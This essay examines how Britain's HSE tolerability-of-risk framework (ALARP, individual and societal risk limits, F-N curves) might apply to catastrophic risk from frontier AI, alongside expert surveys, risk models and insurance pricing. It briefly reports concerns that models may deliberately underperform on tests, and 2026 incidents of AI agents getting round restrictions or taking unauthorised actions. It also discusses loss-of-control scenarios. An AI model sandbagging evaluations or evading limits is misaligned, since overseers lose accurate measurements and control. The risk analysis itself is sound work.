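# Weighing catastrophic AI risk against AI's benefits with tolerability of risk frameworks

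## What the tolerability of risk framework is

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, may bring very large benefits, such as new medicines, faster science and cheaper work of nearly every kind. It could also kill enormous numbers of people, and the chance of that may be small but is hard to estimate. Whoever builds, releases or regulates these models decides, openly or by default, how much of that risk is worth taking for the benefits.

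Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very many people, up to human extinction. People might use a frontier AI model to do what they otherwise could not, such as make a biological weapon or cripple the systems that supply a population with power, water and food. AI systems might also pursue aims that nobody intended and escape human control.

The tolerability of risk framework is how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain, judges dangerous activities that people want for their benefits. HSE places each risk in one of three regions. Some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Others are tolerable if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that whoever is responsible must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The rest are broadly acceptable.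 HSE first published the framework for nuclear power stations and later extended it to all the hazards it regulates under health and safety law.

"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) describes accepting a risk as taking it "pretty well as it is", whereas tolerating it means living with it for certain benefits, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, and reducing it further when possible. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the fullest statement of the framework, treats a risk as tolerable when society as a whole is willing to live with it, even though some people may never agree to run it.

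### How a risk ends up in one region or another

HSE draws the framework as a triangle, with risk rising from bottom to top. An activity's height in the triangle depends on the individual risk and the societal concerns it creates.

Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying from a given hazard. The figure means little unless assessors specify which person. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average is useless because almost nobody hang-glides. Its assessors therefore usually calculate the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site.

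Societal concerns are public objections to a hazard for reasons beyond its estimated risk, such as dread, unfairness or distrust. HSE associates them with hazards that could kill many people at once, are hard to judge by intuition, threaten children or later generations, or endanger some people while benefiting others. It also counts the damage an accident would do to public trust in regulators and government. Societal risk, the yearly chance that a single event kills many people, is one part of these concerns. HSE treats it separately because it thinks society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one person each.

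Societal concerns can determine how an activity is regulated even when few people die from it. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the public wanted such activities to be licensed. Their historical death rate was low, as the official consultation paper pointed out, and Britain normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE describes this as a case where social factors outweighed both individual risk and the comparison of costs with benefits.

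How much individual and societal risk differ depends on how many people an AI catastrophe would kill. If it killed everyone, each person's individual risk would equal the yearly chance of the event. If it killed a million people at random out of roughly eight billion, each person's risk would be about 8,000 times smaller than that chance. An assessor who looked only at individual risk could then miss most of what makes the event frightening.

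### What each region requires

The obligations fall on the duty-holder, which HSE defines as the person or organisation that creates the risk and is legally responsible for controlling it. For frontier AI, the duty-holder would most obviously be the developer, though a company that builds a product on another company's model creates risks of its own.

In the unacceptable region, the duty-holder must change the activity to bring the risk into a lower region, or stop. Benefits do not count, except that HSE allows for "exceptional reasons" to continue such an activity and for emergency crews to run very high risks for a short time to save lives. HSE publishes numerical limits for some risks of death, but an activity can be unacceptable without exceeding one. The danger may be so high, and so hard to control, that nobody can find a measure they would trust to work in practice. Britain banned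 the chemical 2-naphthylamine on this ground in 1967. It is a potent carcinogen that passes straight from solid to vapour, so it is very difficult to keep away from workers. An activity can also be unacceptable because the public, speaking through democratic institutions, considers the controls inadequate even though experts think them adequate. HSE puts the ban on employing under-18s in certain lead work in this category.

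Bans of either kind are rare, according to HSE, because technology can now control most risks and stricter rules usually calm the public. In the same document, HSE goes further than any of its examples by stating that it believes society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". It does not specify how many deaths would be too extreme. Taken literally, the remark could rule out any activity that could conceivably cause human extinction, whatever the odds. Much of the argument over applying the framework to AI depends on whether to take it literally.

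A risk in the tolerable region may continue on three conditions:

- The duty-holder has assessed the risk properly, from the best available scientific evidence or, where evidence is lacking, the best scientific advice, and has used the results to choose the controls.
- The remaining risk is not unduly high and is ALARP.
- The duty-holder reviews the risk periodically, to see whether new knowledge or new techniques call for further controls.

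The condition about assessment looks like the hardest one for frontier AI, since no AI catastrophe has happened and there are no accident statistics to work from. HSE did plan for such hazards. When the likelihood of harm is very uncertain, its assessors shift their attention to the consequences and construct credible scenarios, which can range from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one. They take precautions before the science is settled if there is good reason to think serious harm might occur and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. A plausible causal hypothesis can be reason enough, even without a past disaster. They don't conclude that a risk is absent just because there is no evidence of it, although they concede that a long and thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence.

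None of this produces a probability. It tells the assessor which way to lean without one.

In the broadly acceptable region, risks are about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life, and HSE does not usually ask for further precautions. The two main documents differ slightly on such risks. In the nuclear document, HSE wrote that they "need not claim attention" so long as the regulator is satisfied that they really are that low. By 2001 HSE was stressing that duty-holders are still legally required to take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable, even against risks this low.

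### From a mine roadway to nuclear power

The framework's legal core is older than the three regions. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949, a miner's widow sued over his death in an underground roadway. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary of the judgment, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been "reasonably practicable".

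Lord Justice Asquith explained what that phrase meant. As HSE quotes the judgment, the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only if there is a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The burden of proof was on the Coal Board, not the widow, so the Board had to show that the precaution was plainly not worth the sacrifice.

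Parliament built the same idea into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which followed a review under Lord Robens. Under the Act, those who create risks through work must protect the public as well as their workers, and most of the general duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE says this qualification avoids imposing duties that nobody could fulfil, since nobody can guarantee absolute safety. The Act mostly sets goals and lets duty-holders choose their methods. HSE treats the Act's wording and ALARP as requiring the same tests, although prosecutors must use the phrase in the relevant law.

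The practice of sorting risks into regions came out of an argument over nuclear power, not from the judgment or the Act. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable, both for individuals and for society. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. Until then, according to HSE, people had tended to regard the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts, many of whom believed the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for anybody else.

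HSE published its answer in 1988 and invited comments. Michael Barnes then examined it closely at the inquiry into another proposed reactor, Hinkley Point C, and HSE published a revised version in 1992. The framework's three regions correspond to three questions about any industrial risk. Is the risk so great, or the outcome so bad, that society must refuse it altogether? Is it so small that no further precaution is needed? If it lies between the two, has the operator reduced it to the lowest practicable level, "bearing in mind the benefits flowing from its acceptance"?

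The 2001 document extended the framework beyond nuclear power to everything covered by the 1974 Act. HSE had published a draft in 1999 and received more than 150 responses. The respondents were thinking of factories, railways and chemical plants, and HSE reports that they accepted the framework as universally applicable and named no area where its criteria would cause difficulty.

### Equity, utility and technology

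HSE's reasoning for using three regions rather than a simpler single test starts from research into how safety regulators decide. The research found that they rely on three basic criteria, alone or in combination. Each criterion causes problems when a regulator applies it in every case.

An equity criterion gives every individual an unconditional right to some minimum of protection. In practice, this means setting a maximum level of risk that no one may be exposed to, however much other people would benefit. Its weakness is that regulators may base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, and so alarm the public or achieve safety at disproportionate cost. Critics of strict AI regulation make much the same complaint.

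A utility criterion compares the cost of each safety measure with the harm it prevents, usually in money. This keeps spending in proportion to the harm prevented, but it sets no upper limit on risk, so large enough benefits can justify any risk. It also doesn't account for the view that some hazards are simply wrong to impose.

A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE objects that this ignores cost, and gives the example of furniture makers having to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. For frontier AI, it is at least as serious a worry that the best existing controls may not be good enough.

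The framework applies each criterion in the part of the triangle where it works best. Equity governs the unacceptable region, so benefits cannot justify a risk there. Utility is the main criterion in the tolerable and broadly acceptable regions, though it is deliberately weighted towards safety. Technology supplements the other two in all three regions, mostly in the form of good practice. HSE expects every duty-holder to meet the relevant standards of good practice as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk, and in most ordinary cases this is enough to reach a decision without any calculation. If a new hazard has no established good practice, the decision depends much more on the risk assessment, which is also likely to be weakest for new hazards.

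### Where benefits enter

People accept a risk in the tolerable region because of the benefits that come with it. HSE lists employment, cheaper production, convenience, and basic services such as electricity and water. Electricity is its best example, because it kills a number of people every year but saves many more through heating, lighting and life-support machines. If AI speeds up medical research, its defenders can similarly argue that it saves lives as well as endangering them.

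HSE also counts the benefits lost to a safety measure as part of its cost. When it weighs a proposed rule, it includes the price of equipment and training as well as the choice and convenience people would lose if the rule banned a product. The preface to the 2001 document mentions "benefits forgone" alongside expense. A rule that delayed a useful AI model would have this kind of cost.

It is much less clear whether a developer could cite that cost in its own defence. HSE describes the sacrifice in an ALARP decision as one that the duty-holder incurs: the cost of installing and running the measure, temporary shutdowns, and productivity lost as a direct result. A company that held a model back for six months of testing could probably count some of its own losses. If the delay also meant that patients got treatments later, that loss would fall on the patients, and it seems to belong more in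 the government's calculation than in the company's.

ALARP is also mainly used to decide how an activity should be carried on, and only rarely whether it should be. HSE accepts that if the "very essence" of a business depends on a particular design, it could not use ALARP to stop the business by rejecting that design. It expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. Whether society should have the activity at all depends on whether its risks fall in the unacceptable region, and on politics. For nuclear power, HSE assessed only the risks and safeguards and left "Parliament and the public" to weigh them against the benefits.

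HSE thought it likely that no benefit, however large, would make people willingly accept a major disaster that was certain to happen, unless doing so spared them an even greater misfortune. Whether they should accept the risk of a disaster therefore depends on its probability. In principle, one could multiply each harm by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with the benefits, but HSE admitted that there were no agreed accounting conventions for this calculation.

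### The framework today

The framework is still in force, though its documentation is changing. HSE (2025) has moved the 2001 document to the National Archives and is republishing the framework as web pages. It is also reviewing the ALARP guidelines for its inspectors, which also date from 2001, but says it does not intend to change the principles. On its current page about how it regulates, HSE says that the framework and its principles "have not altered" and that it still relies on them. It adds that the framework describes HSE's own decisions and is not guidance for duty-holders, though some industry bodies use it for their decisions.

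HSE has begun to deal with AI, mostly as something that employers use. For example, it is working with standards bodies on AI that interacts with machinery, and studying how the industries it regulates use the technology. HSE (2026) recorded in its January board minutes that existing law already requires duty-holders to manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI. A badly programmed warehouse robot fits that description much better than a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, so anyone who applies the framework to catastrophic risk from frontier AI is using it for a purpose its designers did not have in mind. In 2001, HSE welcomed others using the framework, as long as they recognised that their context was different.

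## Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe

To place frontier AI in one of the three regions, an assessor needs to know how likely a catastrophe is and how many people it would kill. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation can usually give reasonable figures for both. For frontier AI, there are surveys, models of particular kinds of attack, and proposals to have insurers price hypothetical disasters. None of these yet gives a yearly probability of mass death that an assessor could use directly in the framework, though some are useful for other purposes.

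### How engineers get their numbers

The simplest source for an estimate is a record of past failures. If a type of valve has failed 20 times in 10,000 valve-years of use, an engineer can expect about two failures a year among a thousand valves. HSE warns that even this method can mislead if the sample of accidents is too small, or so wide that it includes accidents that developed differently. It also warns that an old failure rate may not hold once the technology has changed.

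Large disasters are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability from past records, so engineers break them down into smaller events that do have a record. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts, human errors and outside events that could cause it. If two things must both fail, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, as long as the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, the engineer adds the probabilities and subtracts the chance of both.

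An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst coolant pipe, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment fails one time in 10, radioactive material escapes about once in a million years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

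Frontier AI lacks nearly every input to such a calculation, starting with the failure record. Four years have passed without an AI catastrophe, but if the yearly chance was constant, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 53% a year. Showing from experience alone that the chance was below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the choice that assessors then face. A frequentist, who takes probabilities from observed frequencies, may put the chance of something that has never happened at zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior degree of belief and gets a figure above zero, but with so little data that figure depends mostly on the prior.

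Breaking the disaster into smaller events helps less for AI than for a reactor. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment can fail in ways nobody has listed. Event trees also need a clear initiating event, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that a gradual loss of human control over AI might not have one.

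Most current AI risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, but an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Assuming independence can therefore make an attack seem much less likely to succeed than it is. For example, an attack with five steps, each with a 20% chance of success, succeeds about once in 3,000 tries if the steps are independent, but once in five if the same skill decides all five.

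### Asking experts

Because there is no failure record to calculate from, researchers have mostly estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by asking people. The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which used several versions of the question. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 1,321 researchers answered that version, each free to give any number. The median was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers.

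Neither figure is what an assessor needs. HSE works with yearly risks, but the question had no time limit. If 5% is the total risk over a century, the yearly risk is about 1 in 2,000, but if it is the total over 20 years, the yearly risk is about 1 in 400. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a version of the question limited to the next 100 years. The question also combines human extinction with outcomes in which people survive but are powerless. It doesn't cover a disaster that kills a hundred million people without leading to either outcome, which any safety regulator would want to know about. The answers are also three years old, and the field has moved very fast since.

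Well-known individuals disagree even more than the averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of this disagreement arises because "doom" can mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, but most of it probably has other causes.

Field (2025) surveyed experts to find out why they disagree about existential risk from AI, as reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that someone can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overdone. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable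 agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The "tool" group knew less about the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals, such as preserving themselves, whatever their final goals.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity lowers concern. Alternatively, worried people may read more about what worries them, and the 10% response rate makes either conclusion shaky. Still, the two clusters help explain why averaging works badly here. The respondents disagreed about what kind of thing AI is, so their answers can't be treated as noisy measurements of one quantity.

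In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard to test whether hearing the arguments changed their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the book's case and answered objections. The mean estimate, assuming a largely unimpeded AI industry, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

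The views of people who choose to attend a talk on that book don't show what AI researchers think. The change in the audience's estimates is more interesting than the estimates themselves. Those who were nearly new to the subject changed their estimates by 12 percentage points on average in about an hour, and no measured failure rate would change that much so quickly.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The result is hard to count as independent evidence, because language models learn from what people have written, very likely including the earlier surveys. Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in using AI systems to estimate AI risks.

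HSE accepts expert judgment when nobody can test the rival hypotheses, but says that confidence in that judgment depends on how the assessor chooses the experts and manages their biases. By that standard, the surveys are poor evidence for any particular number, such as 5% or 16%, but much better evidence that many people who work on AI don't consider the chance negligible.

### Modelling particular attacks

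Another group has tried to rebuild the engineering method with expert judgment in place of failure records. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general approach. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they calculate:

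expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

The team first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat reports and past cases. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task from two standard tests of hacking ability. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The experts gave best guesses and ranges, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. To cover all nine scenarios, the team prompted language models to act as experts. Finally, the team ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew values from the ranges and combined them to give a spread of possible losses.

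In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which pulled the averages down. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts were much more pessimistic than the simulated ones, and their estimates implied increases in risk that were sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage, which seems right.

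For catastrophic risk, the models' omissions are a bigger problem than the quality of their inputs. The models estimate harm in dollars rather than deaths, and the method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack. The experts estimated averages, but much of the expected harm may come from rare, extraordinarily damaging attacks, which people are bad at estimating by intuition. Other researchers have tried to estimate risks closer to mass death. Righetti and Halstead, whose work Murray and colleagues describe, estimated how much the chance of a deliberate epidemic would rise if AI enabled more science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. Such estimates are conditional, so someone still has to estimate how likely the condition is.

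Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover a few chosen scenarios and omit the rest. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high to tolerate, but not that it is low enough.

We also can't check the models by comparing predictions with outcomes, because the outcomes are the catastrophes everyone is trying to avoid. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions. Two models might disagree widely about the expected damage but agree on which safeguard reduces it most. A developer could then choose between safeguards, but still wouldn't know whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

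### Where AI falls on HSE's uncertainty chart

An appendix to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* contains a chart for hazards that ordinary risk assessment cannot handle. The chart plots uncertainty rather than risk, with likelihood becoming less certain from top to bottom and consequences becoming less certain from left to right.

In the upper left corner, assessors know enough about likelihood and consequences to assess the risk conventionally and test their assumptions. At the bottom, they know so little about likelihood that they assume the event will happen and look only at its consequences. On the far right, they can't judge the consequences, so they assume some. With a chemical that might cause cancer, for example, they assume that exposure will cause it and impose very strict controls. The further down or to the right they go, the more cautious their assumptions become and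 the less anyone can test them. Where both kinds of uncertainty are greatest, the chart leads "towards ignorance", which for HSE means not even knowing which factors matter.

Different risks from frontier AI belong in different places on this chart. Ransomware is fairly near the upper left, since criminals use it constantly and many victims can count their losses. A pandemic started with AI's help belongs near the bottom left. Past pandemics give some idea of how many people a new one could kill, but nobody knows how often people will try to start one, or succeed. Loss of control lies well towards the lower right. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has no relevant historical data, and its possible consequences range from an expensive nuisance to extinction.

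An assessor who applies the chart mechanically to that last case reaches an answer too easily. They assume that humans will lose control, assign extinction as the consequence, and conclude that no benefit could justify the risk. The same steps would rule out any technology for which someone could imagine a scenario ending in extinction.

HSE's conditions for taking precautions guard against this. There must be good reason to expect serious harm, such as a resemblance to activities already known to be dangerous or a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm would come about, and the scenarios must be credible. Whether loss of control meets these conditions depends almost entirely on which scenarios count as credible. Field's two groups would judge that differently, so the conditions would not resolve their disagreement.

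The chart is more useful for deciding what to examine. If assessors assume a dangerous event has happened, they have to ask what would limit the damage, and they can often answer that without a probability. HSE says it would not license a reactor of the Chernobyl type, because under certain conditions the cooling water can turn to steam and speed up the nuclear reaction, which produces still more heat. This objection to the design holds whatever the estimated accident rate. A comparable test for an AI system might be whether its operators could still shut it down after it had begun to misbehave. A system that failed this test would be a poor candidate for the tolerable region even if nobody knew how likely misbehaviour was.

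### The risks that nobody has listed

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse AI companies of ignoring what they don't know. They reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of March 2025. Broadly, the companies identified foreseeable routes to disaster, tested their models for the abilities each route would require, and planned safeguards for models that had them. Collman and colleagues compare the task to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the detectable mines isn't enough.

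Collman and colleagues argue that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers may miss an ability and a capable model might underperform on purpose. Safeguards may also fail without anyone noticing, and some routes to disaster will not have been identified. An estimate of total risk should allow for each of these, but none of the five policies included a process for producing such an estimate or specified how much remaining risk the company would accept. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company could justify such an omission by showing that the risk is small, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the ability.

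The omission matters because the unlisted routes could carry most of the risk. If, hypothetically, the listed routes carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and the unlisted ones carry 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 1,000, and further work on the listed routes will barely change it. Nobody has a method for estimating the unlisted part. An optimist would choose a tiny number, while Collman and colleagues would choose a large one because they believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence at the present level of understanding. Their argument shows that the companies had not justified their confidence, but not that the risk is high.

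### Pricing a disaster in advance

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a number even if it is a guess, and the risk modellers agree. Murray and colleagues point out that if someone predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime losses and losses don't rise, reviewers can correct the model, but they have much less to correct if the prediction was only of a "significant" rise. Ziosi and colleagues worry about false precision, warning that a numerical score can hide the uncertainty behind it, especially when it is used to compare very different risks.

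*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, sees this as a way to get rough numbers for events that have never happened. In one terrorism scenario, reproduced in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), a car bomb explodes in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres. The government specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed. Insurers then estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims.

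Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write detailed AI disaster scenarios while a separate group of underwriters estimated how likely each was and how much loss it would cause. In their simplest model, disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a random loss, so the expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. They argue that the special difficulty with AI is that nobody can estimate either number until somebody has described what might happen. A drug regulator knows what liver damage is, even though it may not know how often a new medicine will cause it. Repeating the exercise would gradually identify disasters that nobody had imagined. They think it could also temper excessive pessimism, because underwriters would give implausible scenarios little weight.

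The precedent is narrower than the proposal, because in the Atlanta exercise insurers estimate only what they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that is. This is close to HSE's procedure for the bottom of its chart, and it could work well for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. But underwriters asked to estimate the likelihood of such an attack would be guessing like everyone else, at least at first. Insurance can't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay claims.

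### What the incidents of 2026 add

During 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents had got round restrictions or taken unauthorised actions. Safety engineers would call these accident precursors, meaning events that could begin a sequence leading to disaster but stop early. Because precursors are far more common than disasters, they can supply some of the missing figures for an event tree, such as how often agents break their limits and how often monitoring catches them. They also strengthen the case for precaution under HSE's rules, because the early steps of some loss-of-control scenarios are now supported by evidence as well as theory.

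Minor incidents cannot be used to estimate the probabilities of the later branches. If 20 comparable incidents occur and none leads to disaster, we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster per incident is below about 14%. Extreme events may also differ in kind from small ones, for instance if they require a much more capable system or one that hides what it is doing. In that case, we could not estimate their frequency from minor incidents, however many there were. The number of reported incidents is also hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues found near misses poorly documented and worried that developers publicise good results more than failures. Reported incidents may rise because agents are misbehaving more or because developers have started looking for misbehaviour.

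### Who gains from a low estimate

Collman and colleagues argue that AI companies have a strong incentive to avoid estimating total risk honestly, because the answer could discourage investors and make policymakers question whether the companies should exist. A company that does produce an estimate can get a low one without lying, for example by modeling only a few scenarios or by replacing human experts with simulated ones, which gave lower estimates in the ransomware comparison.

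A company can also make a risk look smaller by choosing the unit in which it states the probability. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* explains that the same harm can look improbable per interaction and probable per year. A chance of one in 100 million per conversation sounds negligible, but at a billion conversations a day it means an average of ten harms a day. Kasirzadeh (2024) warns in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that a company could also argue for a higher death toll in the definition of a catastrophe so that its own system counted as less risky.

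Using outside assessors may not remove the developer's influence over the estimate. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and might be able to block unwelcome findings. Insurers that have sold cover have a better incentive, because they lose money if their estimate is too low. They have much less at stake when they are only answering a government questionnaire.

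Incentives can also push estimates up. Campaigners against advanced AI have reason to prefer high estimates, and Soares had a book to promote. But high estimates don't help justify releasing a model, as a developer's low estimate can. That is a good reason to ask developers for cautious upper estimates when deciding whether a risk is tolerable, as Jackson and colleagues also suggest for risk thresholds. It is also a reason to keep the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, as the *Edwards* judgment did.

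## The limit above which benefits no longer count

HSE has published one limit on the risk of death to any single person and another on the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. The second limit can be dozens of times stricter than the first for an accident that could kill everyone living near a chemical plant, and it is nearly 100 million times stricter for human extinction.

### The limits for one person

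HSE based its individual limits on risks that people already ran. In the 1992 edition of its nuclear document, it judged that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and it made that the limit for workers. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a higher risk. HSE thought any one large plant should expose the public to at most a tenth of the workers' limit, so the public's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly the average person's chance of dying in a traffic accident at the time. A risk below one in a million a year, about the chance of being electrocuted at home, is broadly acceptable.

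Michael Barnes proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public near Hinkley Point C. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large plants in any industry, but adopted Barnes's figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations because a new station could meet it. HSE is also stricter about new housing near chemical plants than about existing houses, since refusing planning permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. Both policies are precedents for holding AI models not yet trained to a stricter standard than those already in use.

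Few activities come near the individual limits. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work. HSE says the limits "rarely bite", partly because a hazard that reaches them usually provokes public objections, which then matter more than the limits.

### Canvey Island

HSE proposes that the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where oil, gas and chemical installations stood close to homes.

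United Refineries got planning permission for another oil refinery there in 1973. An exploratory public inquiry considered whether to revoke the permission, and ministers then asked for a study of all the existing and proposed installations (Hansard, 1978). The UK Atomic Energy Authority's safety engineers carried out the study for HSE, which published the results in June 1978. In a Commons debate that August, the local MP said the report showed that the existing risks were "undeniable, unacceptable, and must be reduced" (Hansard, 1978).

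The companies reduced the risks. British Gas, for example, expected to cut its stock of liquefied petroleum gas from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000 by mid-April 1979, according to Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock*. After the improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE's limit therefore began as a political judgment about one place where the plants and houses already existed, rather than as a result derived from a theory of how many deaths a society should risk.

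HSE has also attached different death tolls to the same frequency. In 1992, it estimated that an accident at Canvey with more than 1,500 casualties had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. A committee studying the transport of dangerous substances treated 500 deaths at that frequency as just tolerable. By 2001 HSE, still citing Canvey, was using 50 deaths, making the limit ten times stricter.

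### From 50 deaths to eight billion

To extend a limit from one death toll to others, engineers use an F-N curve. For every number N, the curve shows how often they expect accidents that kill N or more people. They draw the limit as a line on the same graph, and an activity passes if its curve stays below the line everywhere. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, gives the general formula for such a line:

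highest tolerable yearly frequency of N or more deaths = C / N^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. On logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of −1, which TU Delft calls risk neutral. If α is 2, the slope is −2 and such accidents must be 100 times rarer, which TU Delft calls risk averse.

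HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, draws a line with a slope of −1 through the 50-death point. C is then 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, so frequency multiplied by deaths may not exceed 0.01. A line with a slope of −2 through the same point has a C of 50² × 1/5,000, or 0.5. The table extends both lines to the death tolls that people fear from AI. The results are only illustrative, because HSE designed its limit for industrial sites.

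| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable yearly chance, slope −1 | Highest tolerable yearly chance, slope −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion (1 in 800 billion) | 1 in 128 million trillion |

Starting from 500 deaths instead of 50 would make every figure in the slope −1 column ten times more lenient. For extinction, that difference is small compared with the effect of the choice of slope, which changes the figure by a factor of 160 million.

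The slope of −1 has better support in Britain. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, reported for HSE that reviews had found little evidence of public aversion to large death tolls as such. People seemed to respond more to dread, whether a government or company was to blame, and whether an accident suggested more would follow. This fits poorly with HSE's view that society minds one large accident more than many small ones. But the reviews drew on disasters that most of society survived, so they are weak evidence about extinction, which would also prevent all future human lives.

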